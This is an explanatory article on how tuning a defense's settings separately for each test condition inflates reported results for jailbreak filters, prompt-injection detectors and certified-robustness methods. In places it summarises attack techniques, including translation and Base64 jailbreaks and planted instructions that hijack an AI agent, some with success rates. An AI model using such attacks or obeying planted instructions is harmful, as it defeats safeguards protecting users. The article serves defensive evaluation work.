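# Per-condition tuning in evaluations of AI safety defenses

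## What is per-condition tuning, and why can a deployment not use it?

Per-condition tuning means choosing an AI safety defense's settings separately for each kind of test and reporting the best result from each. In deployment, an operator usually has to choose one setting for all traffic before seeing any of it. The reported results then don't describe any system that could be deployed, and they look better than what any single setting would achieve across the tests.

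Goehausen and Sousa (2026) name "per-dataset threshold tuning" in *GATE AI* as one of two systematic weaknesses in published tests of filters for language models. They were presenting their own filter, so they had a motive to find fault with other people's results, but the complaint is easy to check against any results table that lists its settings.

### Terms

A *defense* is anything a developer adds to an AI system to stop people from making it misbehave. One example is a filter that checks each message before it reaches a chatbot and blocks suspicious ones. Many of these filters are meant to detect *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

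A *configuration* is one complete choice of everything the defender can set: the model, the filter's threshold, the noise level, the strength, the mode, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's messages). For example, "Model M, cautious system prompt, filter at 0.7" is a configuration. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also includes the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is. This is reasonable, since changing the temperature can change how often attacks succeed.

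A *condition* is one of the situations in which evaluators test a defense, such as an attack type, an attack strength, a category of prompt or a dataset. For example, *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tests jailbreak detectors on twelve attack families, and one of these conditions is jailbreaks that rely on translation into Zulu.

A *threat model* is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For example, the attacker might be a user who wants instructions for making a weapon, knows which filter is running, and can send any text but cannot alter the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim that the defense works. The paper also advises assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works.

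The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result. If 20 of 100 jailbreak prompts succeed, it is 20%. *Over-refusal* means refusing or blocking a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question that contains the word "kill". For a detector, the *true-positive rate* is the share of attacks it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs it flags. A detector that flags 80 of 100 attacks and 2 of 100 ordinary questions has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

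Most detectors produce a score, and the defender must choose the threshold above which a message counts as an attack. The threshold and the two rates that result from it are called the *operating point*. For example, a threshold of 0.7 might catch 80% of attacks and flag 2% of harmless messages. Tehabsim and colleagues set their threshold by scoring a collection of harmless prompts and finding the score that only a chosen fraction of them exceed. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a chosen false positive rate of 1%, about ten prompts score above the threshold. This calculation uses no attacks, so a defender can do it before seeing any.

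### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. An input filter has three settings, each of which gives the most weight to different clues, and the evaluators test each setting against three attacks. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks the filter blocks.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 90 | 40 | 55 | 61.7 | 40 |
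| Setting 2 | 60 | 85 | 50 | 65.0 | 50 |
| Setting 3 | 50 | 45 | 88 | 61.0 | 45 |
| Best of each column | 90 | 85 | 88 | 87.7 | 85 |

The bottom row is the *upper envelope* of the table, meaning the result of the best setting for each condition. A paper that prints only this row reports block rates of 90, 85 and 88, a mean of 87.7. The best single setting, setting 2, averages 65 and drops to 50 against attack C. The difference between the two means, here 22.7 points, is the *tuning gap*. The envelope can never be lower than the best single setting, so any error makes the defense look better than it is.

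Per-condition tuning gives better results than a single fixed setting only when different settings do best in different columns. If these settings differed only in their threshold on one score, the strictest would block the most of every attack, so it would be the best choice in every attack column. But it would do worst in a column for harmless requests, so adding one would create a gap.

Columns with different winners are fairly common in real data. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several families of detector for prompt injection, an attack that puts an attacker's instructions into text the model reads. The best detector changed from one test regime to another. An older result on images shows nearly the same pattern as the invented table, with a much wider gap. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*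 (2019) covers classifiers of handwritten digits that were trained on tampered images, a standard way to make a classifier resist tampering. The attacks differ in how they limit changes to an image. An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker alter every pixel a little, an ℓ1 limit caps the sum of all the changes and so allows large changes to a few pixels, and an ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the change. The cells give the percentage of images that each model classified correctly under attack.

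| Model trained against | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ1 attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 90.3 | 13.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| ℓ2 only | 0.4 | 69.2 | 43.4 | 0.4 |
| ℓ1 only | 0.0 | 38.5 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| All three at once | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |

Taking the best score in each attack column would give 90.3, 69.2 and 70.0, a mean of 76.5, while the best of the three specialist models averages 37.7 across the three attacks. The last column counts an image only if the model withstands every attack on it, which is stricter than an average, and by that measure the specialists are close to useless. The jointly trained model is the only one of the four worth deploying, but a table of winners would leave it out because it has the best score in none of the three attack columns. The researchers who developed it published the full table and treat the all-attacks figure as the common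 measure.

### Why the defender cannot collect the best row

To get 90, 85 and 88 in practice, the operator of the invented filter would have to use setting 1 against attack A, setting 2 against B and setting 3 against C. But the operator has to fix the setting before the attack arrives, without knowing which attack it will be. A *deployable configuration* is one that the operator can fix in advance and that handles every condition. It may include a rule that picks settings based on what the system can observe, but that rule is then part of the configuration and has to be tested against the same attacks.

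An operator can perhaps recognise the attack sometimes, since a request encoded in Base64 looks distinctive, but doing so is hard in general. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe detecting that a model is under attack as an ongoing challenge. They cite a result that detecting adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so a defender who tries to identify the attack before choosing the right classifier may face a problem as hard as the original one. The result does not directly cover jailbreaks, but a jailbreak attacker who learns that the filter treats some visible feature specially can remove or fake that feature.

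A better reply is that a deployment could run all three settings at once and block whatever any of them flags. This would score at least 90, 85 and 88 in the three conditions, but it is a fourth configuration, and the table doesn't include its false-positive rate. The combined filter blocks every harmless message that any one setting would block, so three settings with false-positive rates of 1% each could reach 3% together. There would be no objection if the evaluation had tested the combination and reported its false-positive rate. This approach also works only because a filter can block a message when any one setting flags it. A classifier has to choose one answer, and Tramèr and Boneh (2019) warn in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of tampering, may be robust to neither.

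Tramèr and Boneh also show that a good single configuration may not exist. In their toy task, a classifier gets many weak clues and one strong clue, which matches the right answer with some probability that can be high. An attacker who can change every clue slightly can overturn the weak clues but not the strong one, so a classifier that reads only the strong clue resists this attack. An attacker who can change one clue a lot can flip the strong clue but barely moves the sum of the others, so a classifier that adds up the weak clues resists this second attack. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can average less than 50% error across the two attacks, which is the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer. A table with a separate classifier for each attack could still show two good results, even though no single classifier could achieve both.

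### What the attacker may do and the defender may not

Taking the best of several results can be legitimate, and attackers do it all the time. When the invented filter is at setting 2, attack C gets through half the time, but a reader of the printed row would expect no attack to get through more than 15% of the time. An attacker who sends A, B and C in turn would get at least one through 74.5% of the time if the outcomes were independent.

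*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one constructed after the defense has been completely specified, with knowledge of how it works. The attacker can try many attacks and keep those that succeed, but the defender learns which setting would have been best only after the harmful answer has gone out. The maximum over attacks therefore describes a real threat, but no real system can achieve the maximum over defenses. Carlini and colleagues accordingly advise evaluators to count, for each test input, the most successful of all the attacks they tried, because the average for each attack can hide inputs on which another attack would have worked.

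Retrying alone makes an attack much more likely to succeed. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an AI agent by planting malicious instructions in the data it handled. The average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt at each task to 80% with 25.

An attacker's maximum score still needs a stated budget of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine an earlier comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another scored 31%. The first was scored on the best of 392 responses to each prompt, and the second on a single response. A prompt with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two scores measure different things. The 392 responses were eight samples at each of 49 configurations of the target model's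 decoding settings, so the first score is a maximum over configurations. That is fair when the attacker controls those settings, but when the defender controls them, taking the best result over configurations gives a score that no deployment can achieve.

### Faults that resemble it

Per-condition tuning is easy to confuse with *tuning on the test set*. Suppose the evaluators try all three settings on the test prompts, see that setting 2 does best, and report its mean of 65. The figure is probably a little high, since part of setting 2's lead may be luck with those particular prompts, but someone could run the filter at that setting. Choosing the setting on separate data fixes this problem. It doesn't fix per-condition tuning, because if evaluators used separate data to pick the best setting for each attack, the reported row would still need three settings at once. *Deflecting Adversarial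 Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) avoided both problems. It chose the three parameters of its image defense using 300 images kept out of the reported results, and although it noted that the best parameters for one attack may not be the best for another, it used a single setting against all of them.

*Testing only weak attacks* is a problem with the columns of the table. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time against CAISI's agent, but attacks that red-teamers developed for the agent's specific model succeeded 81% of the time. Carlini and colleagues warn of a related mistake, in which developers overestimate a defense's robustness because they test it on the same attack they trained it against. Either mistake can make a defense look good even if it has one fixed configuration. And even if evaluators used strong adaptive attacks in every setting, a deployment still could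 not achieve the best result from each column.

*Releasing a different model from the one tested* means that the results can't be assumed to apply to the released model. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release the model they evaluated, since otherwise later comparisons may not be like for like. Developers in that case could have released the tested system, whereas with per-condition tuning there is no single tested system to release.

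An evaluation can avoid per-condition tuning and still be simple. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) takes three published prompt-injection detectors, sets one threshold for each to flag about 1% of harmless prompts, and keeps those thresholds fixed as the attacks change.

Researchers can tune per condition in good faith. A researcher may want to know how well a method can do against one attack when nothing else matters, and the best setting for that attack answers the question. Authors often disclose the practice in a caption. Goehausen and Sousa criticize per-dataset thresholds but also use them in some comparisons. Their headline results use one threshold for all 16 datasets, but to compare with competitors they re-tune it on each dataset to match each competitor's published false-positive rate. They disclose this and add that choosing a threshold on the same rows used for scoring slightly overstates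 the result. Readers can discount the numbers if they see such a note, but not if they see only the average quoted in an abstract or copied into another paper's comparison table.

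## How much can it inflate a result?

Per-condition tuning can inflate a result by anywhere from zero to most of the reported score. The amount depends on how strongly different conditions favor different settings and on how noisy the measurements are. A larger test reduces the inflation that comes from noise, but not the inflation that comes from different attacks favoring different settings.

### The inequality behind the tuning gap

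Write R(c, a) for the score of configuration c under condition a, where a higher score is better for the defender. For the invented filter, R(setting 2, attack B) is 85. The mean of the upper envelope is never lower than the mean of the best single configuration:

mean over a of [max over c of R(c, a)] ≥ max over c of [mean over a of R(c, a)]

To prove this, let c* be the configuration with the highest average. In every condition, the best score is at least R(c*, a), since c* is one of the candidates. Averaging both sides over the conditions preserves the inequality, and the average of R(c*, a) is the right-hand side.

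The two sides are equal only when c* scores best or ties for best in every condition. Otherwise the left side is larger, and the difference is the tuning gap, which is 22.7 points for the invented filter.

The gap also has a limit. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and there are n conditions of equal weight. The configuration with the highest score in the envelope keeps that score in its own condition even if it scores zero in all the others, so its average is at least 1/n of the envelope's average. If a paper reports an envelope average of 90, the best single configuration could therefore average as little as 30 over three attacks, or 9 over ten.

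### Weights, worst cases and the list of candidates

An average over conditions depends on how much each condition counts. The proof works for any weights, but the size of the gap changes with them. It also works if the worst case replaces the mean, because the envelope is at least as high as c* in every condition. These are the results for the invented filter:

| How the attacks count | Upper envelope | Best single setting | Gap |
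|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 87.7 | 65.0 (setting 2) | 22.7 |
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 89.3 | 81.5 (setting 1) | 7.8 |
| 35% A, 27% B, 38% C | 87.9 | 63.2 (setting 1) | 24.7 |
| Only the worst case | 85.0 | 50.0 (setting 2) | 35.0 |

If nearly all attacks are of type A, setting 1 is nearly always the right choice, so using it for every attack loses little. The gap is largest when all the settings do equally well on average. This happens with the 35/27/38 mix, where the three settings each average about 63 and the gap is 24.8 points.

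The worst-case row matters most when attackers can choose their method, since they will look for the attack that the deployed setting handles badly.

The gap also depends on which configurations the researchers tried. For the three specialist models for handwritten digits, the envelope averaged 76.5 and the best single model averaged 37.7, a gap of 38.8 points. Adding the jointly trained model leaves the envelope unchanged, because it isn't the best model under any condition. But its average of 65.2 is the highest of any single model, so the gap falls to 11.3 points. A large gap can therefore mean either that the conditions conflict or that the researchers didn't try a good compromise.

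### Real differences and selection noise

So far the table entries have stood for true scores. In practice each is an estimate from a limited number of prompts, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. If ten equally good settings are run on the same test, one will score highest by luck.

This is known as the *optimizer's curse*. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The setting that looks best has an estimate at least as high as the truly best setting's, and a true score no higher. So its estimate minus its true score is at least as large as the same difference for the truly best setting. If the estimates are unbiased, that difference averages zero for the truly best setting, so it averages zero or more for the setting that looks best.

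*The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) describes a decision problem with nearly the same structure as a table of winners. A decision-maker will face one of several situations and must choose between two options in each. The natural method is to estimate the value of both options, take the higher estimate in each situation and average these over the situations, but that average is too high. The decision-maker learns which situation has arisen before choosing, so separate choices are legitimate and the error comes entirely from noise in the estimates. A safety filter's operator usually doesn't know which attack is coming, so real differences between settings also inflate the result.

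The size of the noise depends on the number of settings, K. If all K are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate is too high by this much on average, according to a table that Ben-Haim reproduces:

| Number of settings K | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum, in standard errors | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 |

Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 20% against each of ten settings of a defense, and the evaluators try 100 prompts on each. The standard error of each measured rate is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 100, which is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The best-scoring of the ten settings should look about 1.54 standard errors, or 6 points, better than it is. The paper would then report an attack success rate of about 14%, although the rate in use would be 20% with any of the settings. With 1,000 prompts per setting,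 the gap would be just under 2 points.

Testing more conditions doesn't reduce this error if the evaluators pick the best setting separately for each one. With ten attacks of this kind, each reported rate is about 6 points too low, and so is their mean. If the evaluators instead pick the one setting with the best average over all ten attacks, each average covers 1,000 prompts, and the expected error is about 2 points. The measured tuning gap would be about 4 points even though the ten settings are identical.

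These figures assume independent errors. Evaluators usually test every setting on the same prompts, which can reduce the noise a lot. A sample with many hard prompts makes all the settings look worse, so it doesn't favor any of them. How much sharing prompts helps depends on where the 20% comes from. If one prompt in five always succeeds and the others never do, ten equally good settings tested on the same prompts all get the same score, so picking the best one doesn't inflate the result. If every prompt has a 20% chance on each attempt, sharing prompts doesn't help, because the noise comes from the attempts. Real tests fall between these two cases. When the errors of each pair of settings have correlation ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 reduces the 6 points to 3.

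Noise also inflates the winner's score less when one setting is clearly better than the rest, but the inflation shrinks slowly as the gap grows. In a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the inflation for three options with evenly spaced true values. With a spacing of one standard error, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard errors on average (the original article gave 0.22), compared with 0.85 when the options are equal. In the 100-prompt example, if three settings truly differed by 4 points each, the winner would still look about 2 points too good.

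Retesting the chosen winners on new prompts removes this error but leaves the real differences. For the ten equal settings, the measured attack success rate goes back to about 20%. But if the invented filter's table shows true scores, new prompts will again give about 90, 85 and 88.

Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, measured both parts in a different field, using programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. Different programs are fastest on different puzzles. They ran 21 randomized programs 50 times on each of 50 puzzles and scored them by average running time, with a heavy penalty for failing to finish.

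| How the program was chosen | Average penalized time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| One program for all puzzles | 21,350 |
| Fastest single run on each puzzle | 5,961 |
| Program with the best average over 50 runs on each puzzle | 8,367 |

Taking the fastest single run, the usual method, gives an apparent gap of 15,389 seconds. About 2,400 seconds of this, or 16%, was luck, and the rest was a real difference between programs. The part due to luck grew with the number of programs and shrank when the researchers averaged over more runs. The 16% figure is specific to these programs, but evaluators of an AI defense could likewise separate luck from real differences by repeating the test on each setting.

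### Settings that act in one direction

A filter's threshold can't produce a tuning gap when only attacks are counted, because the strictest threshold is always best or tied for best. Chance can't change this if every threshold is applied to the same scores on the same prompts.

The gap appears when the score also counts harmless requests. The table below shows another invented filter at three thresholds. The last column averages the percentage of attacks blocked and the percentage of harmless requests let through.

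| Threshold | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests blocked | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (strict) | 5% | 30% | 82.5 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 10% | 87.5 |
| 0.8 (lenient) | 40% | 1% | 79.5 |
| Best of each column | 5% | 1% | 97.0 |

A developer who reports an attack success rate of 5% and an over-refusal rate of 1% has measured the first at the strict threshold and the second at the lenient one. This is per-condition tuning with harmless requests as one of the conditions, and the tuning gap is 9.5 points. Both numbers are accurate, but no single threshold produces both. The mistake is easy to miss if the numbers appear in separate chapters of a report on safety and usefulness.

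Mixing metrics this way can make even a useless filter look perfect. Suppose a filter scores messages at random. It blocks everything at the strictest threshold, so no attack succeeds, and nothing at the most lenient, so it never over-refuses. Reporting the best value of each metric gives 0% attack success and 0% over-refusal. On the average score used above, the filter gets about 50 at every threshold but 100 on the envelope.

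The same trade-off explains why researchers can get better scores by choosing a separate threshold for each dataset. If every dataset contains both attacks and harmless messages, and the score rewards getting both right, the best threshold may differ between datasets. Part of that difference may be real, for instance because the filter rates one dataset's harmless messages as more suspicious, but part may be chance.

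### How large the error is in diagnostic tests

Medical researchers have closely studied the part of the inflation that comes from chance, because a diagnostic test with a numerical score needs a cutoff, just as a jailbreak detector does. In many studies, researchers choose the cutoff that works best on their own patients and then report the test's accuracy on those same patients. Such a cutoff is an oracle threshold, meaning that it is chosen using the labels of the data used for scoring. Several simulation studies, including *Bias in Sensitivity and Specificity Caused by Data-Driven Selection of Optimal Cutoff Values* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008), found that this practice exaggerates accuracy, especially in small samples.

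In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with real patients. They pooled 100 studies of a depression questionnaire, covering 44,503 people, of whom about 10% had major depression, and treated this pool as the whole population. The best cutoff in the pool was a score of 8 or higher, which identified 80.4% of the people with depression and correctly ruled it out in 82.0% of the others. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and chose the best cutoff in each sample, giving equal weight to the two kinds of error.

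| People per sample | True-positive rate overstated by, best cutoff in each sample | True-positive rate overstated by, cutoff fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 0.2 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | −0.1 points |

The share of healthy people correctly cleared stayed within one percentage point of its true value on average. Most of the error was in the true-positive rate, probably because a sample of 100 contained only about ten people with depression. A jailbreak test with thousands of harmless prompts but only a few dozen attacks of each type could have the same weakness.

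In samples of 100, the chosen cutoffs ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of the samples gave a cutoff of 8. All the samples came from one population, so none of this variation reflected a real difference between groups. Researchers have often treated such variation as real, however. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies in which 76% found a best cutoff that differed from the standard one, and 40% of those studies recommended using the new cutoff for their population. Evaluators who find that each attack type has its own best threshold should check whether random samples of a single attack type would vary just as much.

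### Whether the error cancels out in comparisons

Per-condition tuning can make comparisons between methods unfair even if everyone does it. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) found that some methods can gain much more than others.

One study used 13 standard datasets and a classifier with two adjustable settings. In one procedure, the researchers chose the settings once using all the data, then split the data repeatedly to measure the error rate. In the other, they chose the settings afresh for each split, without using the part held out for testing. Choosing on all the data lowered the measured error rate on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. This difference measures only selection noise, since both procedures allowed each dataset its own settings.

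Differences between competing classifiers are often smaller than a bias of a point or less. On the breast cancer dataset, where the error was largest, three classifiers tested without this bias differed by only 0.22 points. A researcher who tuned one of them on all the data could easily have reported that it was better when it had no real advantage.

Cawley and Talbot also tested a popular shortcut, in which researchers choose settings on the first five splits of each dataset and use their median for all the splits. The shortcut lowered one classifier's apparent error rate on a heart disease dataset by 1.01 points and another's by only 0.27. When they used it for the first classifier alone, that classifier appeared significantly better than two classifiers it had roughly tied with under the fair procedure. In another experiment, the shortcut helped most when the method for choosing settings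 was least reliable. For AI defenses, this suggests that a filter with twenty adjustable settings and a small tuning set may gain more from per-condition tuning than a filter with one threshold, even when researchers tune both the same way.

### How much comes from real differences

The best measurements of the real part come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers in this field often tune an algorithm separately for each task, or *environment*. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) proposed a measure of how much an algorithm depends on this tuning. They call it hyperparameter sensitivity, and it is the tuning gap with environments as the conditions. They first rescale the scores in each environment, because raw rewards differ enormously between environments.

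They tested PPO, a widely used algorithm, and six modified versions of it on five simulated robots. Each version had four adjustable settings with five possible values each, giving 625 combinations. They ran every combination 200 times on every robot, for a total of over 4.3 million runs. Because they averaged over so many runs, the gaps they found should mostly be real rather than due to chance.

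The six modifications rescaled the numbers that the algorithm learns from, and some had a reputation for making tuning easier. None of them both raised the tuned score and reduced the gap. Three rescaled the measure of how much better an action turned out than expected. All three raised the score with separate tuning for each robot, but they also widened the gap.

In two of those three versions, the gap grew by more than the tuned score did. The score of the best shared setting equals the tuned score minus the gap, so it must have fallen. Both versions would look better than plain PPO in a table of separately tuned results, but someone who had to use one setting for all five robots would have done better with plain PPO. Per-condition tuning can therefore reverse a ranking even when luck plays almost no part.

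*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a wider comparison of several learning algorithms on 57 control tasks and 54 Atari games, suggests that the problem goes beyond finding the right value for one important setting. For one algorithm, the learning rate mattered most overall on the control tasks, but a different setting mattered more on five of them. On the Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. The amount of tuning each algorithm received could also change which one ranked highest.

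The size of the gap depends on which conditions researchers include. Adkins and colleagues point out that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy environments in which every setting does well. When they left out each of the five robots in turn, the sizes of the gaps changed, but the comparison with plain PPO stayed mostly the same. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which adding one task changes the conclusion. An algorithm called DQN performs well over a broad range of settings on three classic control tasks, so a researcher might conclude that it needs little tuning. Adding a fourth task, in which the program lands a spacecraft, shows that the choice of setting matters. An evaluation of a jailbreak filter on three similar attack types could find a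 small gap for the same reason.

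## Why do certified-robustness tables use a different model for each attack strength?

Certified-robustness tables use a different model for each attack strength because the noise level that works best against weak attacks gives no guarantee against strong ones. Researchers train models at several noise levels and report the best result at each strength in one row. Each number is a valid guarantee for some model, but no single model achieves the whole row. In a widely copied table from 2019, the row's average is 3.75 points above that of the best single model, and in one from 2022 the gap is 8.35 points. The row can also hide a larger drawback, since the models that resist strong attacks misclassify many more ordinary images.

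The tables report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a stated size would alter the answer. That size is the *radius*, usually measured as ℓ2 (Euclidean) distance. In a photograph, a radius of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

### How randomized smoothing works

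Most of these tables come from work on *randomized smoothing*, which turns an ordinary classifier (the base classifier) into one with a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version of the guarantee that later papers use. The method has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise to every pixel of each copy. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, is the same for every image.
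2. Run the base classifier on each noisy copy and count the answers.
3. Return the most common answer.
4. Calculate a lower bound, p, on the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer. If p is above one half, no change shorter than R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer.

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 50% gives 0, 90% gives 1.28 and 99% gives 2.33. If σ is 0.5 and at least 99% of noisy copies get the same answer, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

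The formula comes from the worst case. An attacker who moves the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The new cloud overlaps the old one, so the answers can't all change at once. They change fastest if the base classifier switches answers at a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. For a move of length d, the share of copies with the original answer then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches one half when d equals σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues proved that no base classifier can do worse than this, so the guarantee holds for any network. They also proved that p alone isn't enough to guarantee a larger radius.

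Certifying a radius of 0.5 requires 97.7% of the noisy copies to get the same label at σ = 0.25, but only 69.1% at σ = 1. However, the copies are much noisier at σ = 1, so the base classifier gets more of them wrong. Less noise therefore certifies more images at small radii, while more noise works better at large radii, where low noise would require almost perfect agreement.

The certified radius also has a hard limit, because nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. Even if the model classifies all 100,000 copies the same way, they can only conclude that p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of that number is 3.81, so no image can have a certified radius above 3.81σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.91 for σ = 0.5 and 3.81 for σ = 1.

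Using more copies raises the limit slowly. With a million copies, the limit would be about 4.35σ, enough in principle for σ = 0.5 to reach a radius of 2. But certifying one photograph with 100,000 copies already took 110 seconds.

### One row from three models

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained a separate network for each noise level, because a base classifier has to learn to recognize images under the noise it will face. These are the results, in percent, on 500 test images. The column for radius 0 gives the *clean accuracy*, which is the accuracy on unattacked images.

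| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Mean of radii 0.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.25 |
| σ = 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 20.75 |
| σ = 1 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 19 | 12 | 25.5 |
| Best of each column | 67 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 | 29.25 |

The best single model, σ = 1, averages 25.5% over the four radii, so the tuning gap is 3.75 points. The gap is this small because σ = 1 is the only one of the three models that certifies anything at radii 2 and 3, and it scores not far below the best model at the smaller radii.

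Counting ordinary images (radius 0) as a condition doubles the gap to 7.6 points, with the best-of-column row averaging 36.8% and σ = 1 averaging 29.2%. The model that classifies 67% of ordinary photographs correctly certifies nothing at radius 1, and the one that withstands some attacks of size 3 classifies only 44% of ordinary photographs correctly. Someone who reads the bottom row as one system would wrongly expect it to combine the 67% accuracy with resistance to attacks of size 3.

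CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, shows a similar gap, but a different model does best. The σ = 0.5 model averages 29% over six radii from 0.25 to 1.5, the highest of any single model, and the best-of-column row averages 31.5%. If the radii had gone up to 3, the higher noise level would probably have done best, as it did on ImageNet, so the choice of radii affects which single model looks best.

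Cohen and colleagues disclosed the selection in their summary table, which lists the best σ at each radius and that model's clean accuracy. But one row appears to contain a mistake. It lists σ = 0.5 as the best noise level at radius 2, with 19% certified accuracy and 57% clean accuracy, although sampling limits σ = 0.5 to a certified radius of 1.91. The full results in their appendix show 0% certified accuracy at radius 2 for σ = 0.5 and 19% for σ = 1, whose clean accuracy is 44%. A developer who used the summary table to choose a model for radius 2 would have deployed one with no guarantee at that radius. The mistake would be hard to make in a table with one row per model.

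### Larger searches

Later papers chose from many more models. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained the base classifier on noisy copies of images that an attack had altered. They call their main curves "upper envelopes" and say they chose the best model for each radius from a grid of settings. For CIFAR-10, the grid has four noise levels, four attack sizes, two attack methods, five numbers of attack steps and four numbers of noise samples, which would make 640 models if they trained every combination. For ImageNet, three noise levels, four attack sizes and two attack methods make 24 models.

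| Radius on ImageNet | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best model (%) | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Salman and colleagues, best model (%) | 56 | 45 | 38 | 28 | 26 | 20 | 17 |
| Clean accuracy of Salman and colleagues' model (%) | 65 | 55 | 55 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 35 |

The last row has four different values, so at least four models contributed to the results above it. The paper's main table gives only the certified results, and the clean accuracies are in an appendix.

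Choosing from 24 models instead of three gives the newer method more chances to score well by luck. With 500 test images, the standard error of each result is about 2 points. Eight of the 24 models use each noise level, so luck could add about 3 points to the best result among those eight, though probably less because all the models were tested on the same images. The newer method leads by 7 to 11 points at every radius, so luck can't explain most of its lead.

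Salman and colleagues also plotted the results separately for each noise level. One plot shows the best model at each radius for a given noise level. This is still an envelope, because the attack size and other training settings can change along the curve. Another plot shows one representative model per noise level, so each curve describes a model that someone could deploy.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, made the selection easier to see by printing the clean accuracy beside each certified result. They place a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier. The system adds noise to the image, removes it with one step of the diffusion model and classifies the result. On ImageNet, their certified accuracy is 71.1% at radius 0.5 (clean accuracy 82.8%), 54.3% at 1 (77.1%),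 38.1% at 1.5 (77.1%), 29.5% at 2 (60.0%) and 13.1% at 3 (60.0%). One model can't have three clean accuracies, so a reader can tell without looking at the appendix that the row combines at least three models.

The same notation shows the selection in older work. An earlier method that combines several networks has four different clean accuracies across its five results, so they come from at least four models. Two results with the same clean accuracy could still come from different models, though, because the accuracies can match by chance.

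Carlini and colleagues used the same diffusion model and the same classifier at all three noise levels, so only σ changes along their row. An operator could switch between noise levels without training anything, but each level produces a different smoothed classifier with its own guarantees.

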